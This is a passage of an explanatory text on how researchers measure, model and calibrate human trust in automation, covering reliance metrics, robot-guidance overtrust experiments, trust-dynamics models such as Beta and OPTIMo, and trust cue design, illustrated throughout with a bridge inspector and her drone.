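Suppose three inspectors each disagree with the drone about 200 photographs. The only verdicts are "crack" and "no crack", so one side is right each time. The drone is right in 100 cases and the inspector in the other 100. Relying on the drone when it is right is a hit, and relying on it when it is wrong is a false alarm.

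| Inspector | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Overall reliance | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80 | 50 | 65% | 0.84 |
| Wary | 50 | 20 | 35% | 0.84 |
| Indiscriminate | 65 | 65 | 65% | 0 |

The last column is sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime":

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For the eager inspector, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so d' is 0.84. For the wary one, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is again 0.84.

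The theory assumes that in each disagreement, an inspector forms an impression of how likely the drone is to be right. This impression tends to be stronger when the drone is right than when it is wrong, but the two distributions overlap. She relies on the drone when the impression passes her personal threshold. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, d' is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

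The eager and wary inspectors are equally good at telling good advice from bad, but the wary one has a higher threshold for relying on the drone. More trust in the drone would probably lower that threshold, and so might a busy morning. The indiscriminate inspector relies on the drone as often as the eager one but gets no benefit from choosing when to do so, a difference that reliance rates alone would not reveal. In practice, estimating d' takes many disagreements, because with only a few the hit rate can easily be 0 or 100%, which makes the formula infinite.

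### What bad reliance costs

Sensitivity weights all mistakes equally, though missing a crack usually does more harm than climbing for nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead measure reliance by its effect on the payoff, which can be any score for good and bad decisions. They define reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own.

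The common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, can lead to contradictions. If a person with an AI adviser does better than she would alone but worse than the AI alone, she seems to have relied on it too little. But most of her errors may have come from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying too much. The definition also ignores what she could have known at the time.

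Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information but must choose between the person's answer and the AI's. For example, suppose half of the 200 disagreements came on foggy days. The drone was right in 80 of 100 clear-weather cases but only 20 of 100 foggy ones. The eager inspector followed it 90 times in clear weather and 40 times in fog. If every correct decision earns one point, her score compares with the ideal decision-maker's as follows.

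| Quantity | How to reach it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the same side, whichever is better overall | 100 (50%) |
| Benchmark | Follow the drone in clear weather and the inspector in fog | 160 (80%) |
| Best result at her reliance level | Follow the drone 130 times, at the best moments | 142 (71%) |
| Her actual result | Follow the drone 130 times, as she did | 130 (65%) |

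At her reliance level, she would do best by following the drone in all 100 clear-weather cases and 30 of the foggy ones. Following it would give her 80 correct decisions in clear weather and 6 in fog, and overruling it in the other foggy cases would give her 56 more.

The benchmark is 30 percentage points above the baseline, which is the most that combining the two sides can add. Reliance loss is the share of this gain she loses by relying on the drone too often or too rarely: (80 − 71) / 30 = 0.30. Discrimination loss is the share she loses by following the drone at the wrong moments: (71 − 65) / 30 = 0.20. The indiscriminate inspector has the same reliance loss but a discrimination loss of 0.70, so he does no better than the baseline. Advice to rely less would address less than a third of his loss, and he mainly needs to know about fog.

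Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that they were, but that this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which questions to accept the AI's advice on.

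In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human's answer. The experiment could therefore show little about how well people and AI complement each other.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on the benchmark. When every question is different, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on a given question. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the results in the data, which sets an unrealistically high benchmark. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar questions grouped together, which lowers the benchmark. The method also needs each person's answer before seeing the advice, or a good estimate of it.

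### Following robots in emergencies

Some experiments measure trust by whether people follow a robot. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first entered the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

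Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) says that all of the volunteers followed the robot, but Robinette told R&D World that 37 followed it, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. The first account is true of the main experiment, in which all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The other 16 took part in follow-up tests with different failures. In one, the robot directed people to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still obeyed.

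*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested trust in a robot's advice rather than in guidance. In two experiments, participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight images, each for less than a second and with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their decision at random. Participants knew its advice could be wrong, but not that it was random.

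When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds about two thirds of the time, according to *Study* (2024), a summary by UC Merced. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. These rounded figures are not quite consistent, because accuracy should have fallen only to about 57% if the robot disagreed half the time and people reversed right and wrong choices equally often.

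Random advice makes over-reliance easy to identify, because anyone who was right 70% of the time would have done better to ignore it. But a participant who was unsure of what she saw could reasonably assume that an adviser in an experiment knows something. The robot also kept commenting while participants had two chances to reconsider, so some may have given in to social pressure.

The same group at the University of California, Merced, has since studied guidance in virtual reality and published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it get lost and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. 홍 (2026), in the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, adds that about 300 students experienced either a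 simulated fire, with the smell of smoke and hot air, or a simulated shooting. When the robot asked them to follow, 59% walked past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a less human-looking one. When the robot switched off instead, every participant fled or hid.

That comparison shows that the robot changed what people did. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, an earlier description of the set-up by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, also addresses the worry that participants thought they had to follow the robot. Participants first spend time in another virtual building, where the robot reminds them that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit. If the 300 students formed three equal groups, the 20-point difference between the robots would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The robot's appearance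 probably matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether following the robot shows overtrust. The group defines overtrust as underestimating how likely a robot's advice is to be wrong or how much harm it could do, but they measure whether people follow the robot, which people might do for other reasons. The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stay close to others. A frightened student might therefore follow a robot she considers unreliable because she doesn't want to be alone. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook also raises the possibility that people feel less responsible when a robot seems to be in charge. The students who liked robots more were more likely to follow, which is compatible with both overtrust and a desire for company.

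Results from calmer settings may not carry over to emergencies. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, Robinette's group found that people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

### Delegating to an AI agent

When an AI agent carries out many steps by itself, reliance becomes a matter of how many decisions the user keeps. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company use the same coding agent while thinking aloud. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute for that record. By default, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which made the model's apparently high accuracy meaningless.

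Two of the researchers rated how much control each person kept, on a five-point scale. People who kept more control produced less complete work but understood it better. The rank correlations, which compare the order of participants on two measures, were −0.59 for completeness and +0.73 for understanding.

The paper's abstract also claims that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Submissions from participants who let the agent build the model scored 52% for validity on average, compared with 62% for those who steered it, and the paper reports no significant correlation between delegation and validity. The circular error was common overall, appearing in 11 of the 15 submissions that contained a model, and none of those 11 participants noticed it.

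Participants who reported more trust beforehand were more confident in their results (a correlation of +0.68), but their work was no better. One designer had the lowest trust score and too little expertise to do the task alone. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." She let the agent do much of the work, so inferring her trust from her behaviour would have greatly overstated it.

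Participants also judged their own reliance poorly. The 12 with less expertise rated their usual involvement about one point higher, on average, than the researchers rated it during the task. For the eight experts, the average difference was close to zero. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap.

### Eyes, skin, heart and brain

Bodily signals could in principle reveal the attitude itself, moment by moment and without interrupting the task, but they have to meet the same standards as a questionnaire. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* treats construct validity as the main criterion for any measure of trust. A signal that rises whenever trust falls is of little use for measuring trust if it also rises whenever the work gets harder.

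Eye tracking has the best record. Researchers measure how often and for how long a person looks at the part of a screen or scene where the machine is working. Kohn and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted an automated system less monitored it more, and they recommend eye tracking for tasks in which people can watch the machine. Patterns of eye movement have given inconsistent results. Like other counts of how often people check a machine, gaze can change for reasons other than trust. For example, a driver busy with a phone call may stop watching the car's display without trusting the car any more.

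Mouse movements are another possible source of evidence about trust. A cursor that pauses or swerves on its way to the "accept" button might indicate doubt, but the user could be doubting the decision rather than the machine. None of the 30 measures in Kohn and colleagues' review uses mouse movements.

Some studies have found that skin conductance varies with trust, but it rises whenever people sweat, which they do under stress, during hard mental work and when pleasantly excited. Heart rate has a similar problem, but researchers used it successfully as one part of a combined measure in an experiment with a simulated self-driving car. They expected people who trusted the car to show a smaller jump in heart rate during an accident. Variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls under stress, has had limited success as a measure of trust in automation. Kohn and colleagues doubt that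 skin or heart signals will ever correlate more than moderately with trust, and advise against using either as the main measure.

The headset in the virtual-reality experiments can record gaze and pupil size, but pupil size is hard to interpret as a sign of trust. If a participant's pupils widen during a simulated shooting, she could be doubting the robot or could equally be reacting to the gunshots.

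Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some EEG signals appear when an imperfect machine does something unexpected. A person who trusts a machine should be surprised when it fails, but surprise is not the same as trust. Other methods track blood oxygen in the brain. Researchers have used one of these, which relies on near-infrared light, to study both trust and suspicion. Kohn and colleagues recommend brain measures mainly for studying how trust works, and think routine experiments should avoid them until researchers have validated them further.

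A machine's expressiveness may also affect these reactions. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain study in which people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner.

A few researchers have studied hormones. In one experiment, participants received oxytocin, which earlier studies had linked to trust between people, and then worked with a computer, an avatar or a simulated human. Each was either perfectly reliable or right half the time. Oxytocin changed participants' behaviour only towards the perfectly reliable avatar. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing oxytocin findings in general.

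## How trust changes with experience, and how a machine can estimate it

Questionnaires and sensors measure trust at particular moments, but a user's trust can change every time the machine succeeds or fails. Researchers call these changes over a series of interactions trust dynamics. If they know how successes and failures affect trust, software can estimate a user's trust from the machine's record and ask her about it only occasionally.

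### Pump faults in a simulated plant

Many later models build on an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trial 26 only, and again from trial 40 onward. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply when the faults appeared.

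Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence from earlier ones. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write it as

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t − 1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t − 1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t − 1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, performance is how well the plant ran, and a(t) is random variation. Researchers estimate the φs and As from the ratings. Trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, and on performance and faults on both trials.

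Because of the first term, the effect of a fault fades gradually. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a one-trial fault lowers trust by 2 points. If we ignore the terms for the previous trial's performance and fault, trust will still be 1.2 points lower on the next trial and 0.72 points lower on the one after, even if the pump works perfectly. Lee (1992) also reports in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of faults lasted for several trials. Gao and Lee (2006) call this the inertia of trust in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*.

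In later experiments for the dissertation, Lee applied a similar model to predict how much operators used three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation. The bias term accounts for stable differences between people, so these figures don't show how much of the variation trust alone explained.

Lee and Moray's instructions may also have strengthened the link between trust and performance. They asked participants to judge the plant's predictability and dependability, along with their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that this may have led participants to rate the plant's performance without considering outside causes.

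### When failures do the most damage

Yang and colleagues tested whether failures still affect trust more than successes when failures are frequent. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then picked the one they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. After each choice, they saw a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They then gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures did affect trust more than its successes.

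A failure also lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong too. This is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Suppose the bridge inspector's drone misses a crack. She will probably lose less trust if she happens to climb up and find it than if it goes unnoticed until a piece of concrete falls, even though the miss is equally good evidence about the drone in both cases.

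A success by the automation raised trust more when the user had first answered incorrectly. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and treat it as a bias, but it may be partly reasonable, because recognising a picture that the user got wrong is better evidence of skill than recognising an easy one. Failures lowered trust more when the user had been right unaided, but this effect was marginal.

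In one experiment by Munjal Desai and colleagues, people drove a remote-controlled robot car and could choose how much it did by itself. Dekarske and colleagues report that when the car became less reliable, participants gave it less autonomy and, on average, trusted it less. Desai and colleagues also studied the timing of failures, and *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) reports that failures early in a session led to much lower trust than later ones.

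A single questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show when trust was lost, so Desai proposed plotting a person's trust throughout the session and measuring the area under the trust curve. If the person reports trust at even intervals, this area is roughly their average trust multiplied by the length of the session. The measure reflects the whole session but doesn't show whether trust rose or fell. An inspector whose trust climbs steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 gets the same score as one whose trust falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4, although the second is probably less likely to use the drone the next day.

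### Inferring trust from what people do

Lee and Moray had a trust rating from every trial, but a working robot will rarely get ratings that often. Xu and Dudek's 2015 Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) can also use people's behaviour as evidence of their trust. It treats trust as a latent variable in a dynamic Bayesian network, which specifies how likely each variable's values are given the values of others and repeats this structure at every time step.

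*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists four kinds of observation that OPTIMo uses: whether the robot succeeded, whether the human intervened, any report from the human that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and any direct rating of trust between 0 and 1. In OPTIMo's network, the robot's performance is a cause of trust, while interventions and reports are evidence of it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose the drone's software distinguishes only three levels of trust and starts with a probability for each. The drone then misses a crack, and the inspector takes over the controls.

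| | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the flight | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Prediction after the missed crack | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that she takes over at this level | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability after she takes over | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The software first uses the missed crack to predict how her trust has changed, shifting probability towards low trust. It then multiplies the predicted probability of each trust level by the chance that she would take over at that level, giving 0.24, 0.12 and 0.02. It divides each result by their total, 0.38, to get the last row, which becomes the starting point for the next time step. If she presses a button to report that her trust has fallen, the software can use that report in the same way.

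This method estimates how likely each possible level of trust is, so the software can represent how uncertain its estimate is. But if the inspector took over only because the rules required it, the estimate of her trust would still fall unless the model included the rules as another possible cause.

### Trust as a running tally

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) wanted a model that reproduces three patterns from earlier experiments: present trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes after repeated experience with the same machine.

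They describe trust with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. In this model, α represents good experiences with the machine and β bad ones. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. For example, the inspector's trust might start at Beta(6, 4), with a weight of 1 for each success and 3 for each failure.

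| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| One failure | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Five more successes | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |
| A sixth success | 13 | 7 | 0.65 |

One failure cancels the gain from the first success and more, and it takes six further successes for trust to exceed 0.64 again.

The effect of a success or failure depends on current trust and past experience as well as on the weights. If T is current trust and D is α + β, a success raises trust by wˢ(1 − T) / (D + wˢ), and a failure lowers it by wᶠT / (D + wᶠ). Even with equal weights, a failure changes trust more than a success does when trust is high. Both changes shrink as D grows with experience. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the inspector's trust would be 96 / 130, or 0.74. Another failure would lower it by less than 0.02, compared with almost 0.14 for the failure in the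 table.

If the machine succeeds in a constant proportion r of tasks, trust eventually settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

With the inspector's weights, her trust would settle at 0.75 for a drone that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.33 for one that succeeds 60% of the time. If trust and reliability used the same scale, she would permanently undertrust both drones. For any machine that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, trust would settle at the success rate only if successes and failures had equal weight.

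The model has four quantities to estimate for each person: the starting values of α and β and the two weights. Guo and Yang's method first learns which values are common among previous users. For a new user, it then looks for values that fit her own trust reports and are reasonably common among previous users. It re-estimates them whenever she gives another report.

Because the model only tallies successes and failures, their order does not affect final trust. Suppose the inspector starts at Beta(6, 4) again and the drone succeeds nine times and fails once. Her trust ends at 0.68 whether the failure comes first or last, but her average trust over the ten flights is 0.59 if the failure comes first and 0.72 if it comes last. The model can therefore explain why, in Desai's findings, early failures reduce the area under the trust curve, but it cannot explain a lasting difference at the end.

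### How accurate the predictions are

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones while also steering with a joystick. The drones' threat detector was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each participant, the model learned typical values from the other 38. It then received that participant's first ten trust reports and only every tenth one after that.

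Researchers measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and reported trust. A lower RMSE means more accurate predictions, and large errors count disproportionately because the gaps are squared.

| Model | Average RMSE on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's time-series model | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 |

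The Beta model was typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Guo and Yang attribute its greater accuracy mainly to the way its updates shrink with experience. The other two models use linear rules, in which a failure has the same effect on the hundredth trial as on the first. Chen and colleagues also use a linear rule, with random variation added, to model trust in a robot that clears a table.

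The comparison was not a full test of OPTIMo. Guo and Yang changed both rival models to use only the machine's performance history, so OPTIMo could not use interventions, one of its main sources of evidence. They also left out the simplest possible baseline, which would assume that trust hasn't changed since the last report. This baseline might predict trust quite well, because most participants' trust barely changed in later trials.

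More frequent reports improved the predictions only moderately. The error was 0.059 with a report every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. Increasing the number of initial reports from 5 to 40 reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.068. A designer could therefore interrupt users much less often and lose only a little accuracy.

The Beta model's error was higher in another task. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. At each house, the drone recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about ten seconds, or letting a soldier enter directly, which was faster but risked injury. The model's RMSE was 0.127, even though it received 20 initial trust reports and then one after every fifth house.

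### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

Trust differs widely between people, which the averages don't show. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by average trust and by how well the model predicted their reports, and found three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed roughly as the model predicted. The trust of "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had consistently low trust. Four people reported almost no trust throughout. Bhat and colleagues found the same three groups.

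The largest of these studies is *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). Its 130 participants looked for people in drone photographs while keeping a moving circle in the centre of another screen. A detector that was right in 62% to 70% of trials indicated whether a photograph showed a threat. Participants could accept its result or switch screens to check, which took time away from the circle.

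| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| RMSE of the Beta model | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Trials in which they checked | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Average total score (of 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The model is of little use for oscillators, whose reported trust typically differed from its estimate by about 24 points out of 100. For disbelievers, it was almost as accurate as for the largest group, because trust that stays near zero is easy to predict. Their distrust led them to check more often, but they did not detect threats significantly better, and they lost points on the other task.

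In the largest group, the average weight was slightly higher for successes (2.21) than for failures (1.88). But at the group's starting trust of about 0.64, and with its average values, a failure still changes trust about one and a half times as much as a success, consistent with the rule that failures affect trust more. For disbelievers, the weights were 0.43 for successes and 6.48 for failures.

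These people are called "Bayesian decision makers" because the model fits them well, but they may not reason correctly from evidence, since their weights or starting beliefs could be unreasonable. The number of groups also depends on what researchers measure. Chung and Yang describe a study by McMahon and colleagues that also measured behaviour and found two groups, "followers" and "preservers". Liu and colleagues also found two, "confident" and "skeptical".

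Knowing a new user's group before she first uses a machine would be helpful. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics and found that seven differed between the groups. For example, disbelievers expected less from automation, and oscillators were more extraverted than disbelievers. Bhat and colleagues also found differences in extraversion and expectations of automation, so those two results are more credible than the rest.

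Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to predict each person's group, and were right for 70% of the participants they had set aside for testing. But 70% of the full sample were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that group for everyone would be about as accurate. Their method did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, whom that guess would miss. Chung and Yang had chosen the seven characteristics using all 130 people, including those in the test, which probably made the accuracy higher than it would be with new users.

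### From one task or machine to another

A tally of successes and failures at one task does not directly show how much a person trusts the machine with another. If the drone misses a crack, the inspector may also trust it less to find rust, but probably not much less to fly without hitting the bridge. Harold Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function that assigns each task a level of trust.

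Their model uses a Gaussian process, a method for describing uncertainty about a whole function. According to *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), the process represents a person's initial trust, which then changes according to Bayes' rule. The process includes a correlation for every pair of tasks, so evidence about one task also affects trust in the others. Suppose crack detection has a correlation of 0.8 with rust detection and 0.2 with navigation, and the inspector is equally uncertain about all three. If a missed crack lowers her trust in crack detection by 0.20, her trust in rust detection falls by 0.16 and her trust in navigation by 0.04.

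The correlations should reflect which tasks seem similar to the user, because the model predicts her trust. Tasks that seem similar may be quite different for the machine. Software that finds cracks by looking for sharp edges might be poor at spotting rust, whose edges are often blurred. If the model accurately predicts how her trust transfers between tasks, it could reveal that she overtrusts the drone on a task she has never seen it attempt.

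Trust in one machine can also affect trust in another. In the experiment by Walliser and colleagues, one faulty aircraft reduced informed participants' trust in three accurate ones, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a later study of 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, the pilots monitored four unmanned aircraft for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable aircraft.

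The unreliable aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Perhaps their experience helped them judge each aircraft separately, but the study did not include novices for comparison. With only 13 pilots, it could also have missed a moderate effect. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the work. The team also gave some aircraft different names and capabilities to make them easier to tell apart, but this had no clear effect on trust.

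A person's trust in one machine may affect their trust in another more when the two share a design. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people look for targets on a screen alongside three automated searchers, which differed in colour and reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. Their model combines the current searcher's capability with a general level of trust that carries over between trials. Including this carry-over moderately improved predictions of trust on the next trial. Estimating a person's trust in a fleet of drones may therefore require one estimate for each drone and another for the fleet.

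### Where the models break

Most of these models reduce trust in a machine to a single number. *TIP* (2023), a Beta model for teams in which people also learn from each other's trust, makes this assumption explicitly. A single number can't show that a user trusts some of a machine's signals more than others. In Chung and Yang's experiment, for example, the detector at the 62% reliability level gave 44 warnings, of which only 8 were correct, and 56 all-clear signals, of which 54 were correct. A well-calibrated user would have trusted the all-clear signals and checked the warnings, but her single rating could have been anywhere between her trust in the warnings and her trust in the all-clear signals.

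*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model based on memory instead. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. To predict what a person will expect from the machine, it combines the outcomes of past experiences, giving more weight to those that are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. On a foggy morning, it would give more weight to the inspector's memories of other foggy mornings.

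In a test of the model, people searched aerial images for a target. Before each search, they chose between an automated aid that answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander who was always right but took five seconds. The model's overall estimate of the aid's reliability was similar to participants' ratings. Its estimates can vary with the situation, but it needs information about which features of the situation people notice.

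A second assumption is that everyone can see whether the machine has succeeded. In the experiments with the Beta model, participants received feedback after every trial, but the inspector doesn't. In fog, the drone misses 40 of every 100 cracks, and if she checks only half of the places, she will find about 20 of these misses. If she counts everything else as a success, the Beta model with her earlier weights predicts that her trust will settle at 0.57, whereas with full feedback it would fall to 0.33. The drone's software can't correct for this from its own record, which doesn't include the cracks it missed.

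Gao and Lee show how missing feedback can also prolong undertrust. An air traffic controller can judge a radar display by watching it, without relying on it, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In their model, a person's belief about a machine moves towards its true capability when information is available, and otherwise drifts back towards the initial belief. If the inspector first expected the drone to succeed 40% of the time and keeps it in the van after a bad day, her belief will never rise above 40%, however good the drone is.

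Even a visible result may be hard to classify as a success or a failure. Bhat and colleagues count advice as successful if following it gave a better immediate result than doing the opposite. A recommendation to send in the armoured robot therefore counts as a failure whenever the house is empty, even if caution was sensible. Trust also depends on the size of an error. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that small errors could greatly reduce trust even when they did not affect performance, and that people became less sensitive as the errors grew larger.

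Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability never changes. This becomes a serious problem as experience accumulates. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the inspector in the earlier example would have to see 21 misses in a row before the model predicted trust below 0.5. If the camera had broken, she would surely stop trusting the drone much sooner. Giving old experiences less weight might help, but researchers would need long records of real use to find out how quickly their influence fades. Guo and Yang's participants completed all 100 trials in about an hour, so their data provide little evidence of how trust changes over months.

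### A simulation of longer experience

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated a longer period, with five people and five robots working together for about 33 simulated hours in the main scenarios. In an agent-based simulation, each simulated person or robot follows a few rules, and researchers observe what happens when they interact. People's trust rose when robots succeeded or sent messages, and fell when robots failed.

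To validate the program, Kalluri compared its results with the 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock's group. For four of eight factors, including reliability, the simulated correlation with trust fell within the meta-analysis's confidence interval. The order of the factors by importance was also similar. But Kalluri had tuned parts of the program to the same meta-analysis, so the agreement is weak evidence that it can predict anything new. The four mismatches are more informative because they occurred despite the tuning.

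The program also failed to reproduce the expected result that failures change trust more than successes do. Kalluri gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success and cites 1.50 as the meta-analysis's benchmark, but over whole simulations, total losses of trust averaged only 0.31 times total gains. Kalluri interprets this as a discovery about long-term trust, arguing that failures were rare and that people had many chances to regain trust. But the ratio was only 0.37 even when robots were 50% reliable and failures were common. Other rules in the program probably raised trust faster than failures lowered it.

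The teams' final trust ranking mostly reflects where each team began. Trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, in the team with the least reliable robots, which Kalluri presents as a case of dangerous overtrust. It ended lowest, at 38, in the team with the most reliable robots. However, the program started the first team's trust at 70 and the second's at 20, so trust rose by only 3 points with the unreliable robots and by 18 with the reliable ones.

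Kalluri acknowledges that the validation does not show whether simulated trust changes over time the way real people's trust does. Chung and Yang's experiment collected 100 successive ratings from each of 130 people, and comparing the simulation with those ratings would test this more directly, at least for the first half hour.

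## Designing cues that show how far a system can be trusted

The bridge inspector rarely learns about the cracks her drone misses, so experience alone may never correct her trust. A designer can give her other evidence, such as a fog warning beside each photograph. A trust cue is any information a user can use to judge how far to trust a system. Warnings, probabilities and explanations are trust cues. So are a company's logo, the speed of an answer and a calm synthetic voice, which users may treat as evidence even if nobody designed them for that purpose.

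### Five kinds of evidence, five stages of use

In *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, De Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014) propose a method for choosing cues so that a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. The method centres on a grid that crosses five kinds of evidence with five stages of use. Three of the kinds, intent, performance and process, roughly match Lee and See's purpose, performance and process. The grid adds expressiveness, or how the system communicates, and origin, or where the system and its information come from. In the five stages, the user perceives information, comprehends it, projects what will happen next, decides what to do and carries out the decision.

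De Visser and colleagues apply the method to automation that manages missions for several unmanned vehicles. Suppose one operator supervises four aircraft that are searching for a missing boat. A designer might fill some of the cells like this:

| Evidence | Stage | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Perception | A circle around each reported boat that widens as its position becomes less certain |
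| Performance | Projection | The estimated chance that aircraft 3 will finish its search before its fuel runs low |
| Process | Comprehension | A note that the software identified the boat by radar alone because of cloud |
| Process | Decision | The reasons for sending aircraft 2 instead of aircraft 3, with the risks of each plan |
| Intent | Decision | A statement that the plan puts speed ahead of saving fuel |
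| Intent | Execution | An alert when an aircraft leaves its assigned area, with its current goal |
| Expressiveness | Perception | An urgent tone that sounds only for urgent messages |
| Origin | Comprehension | The source and age of the map behind the search plan |

The grid makes gaps easy to spot. For example, a display might show where each aircraft is and how certain that position is, but not why the software chose a plan. The grid is less helpful for deciding what to leave out. With 25 cells and four aircraft, an operator could face 100 cues. The grid also covers anything that can influence a trust judgement, including a tone of voice unrelated to accuracy.

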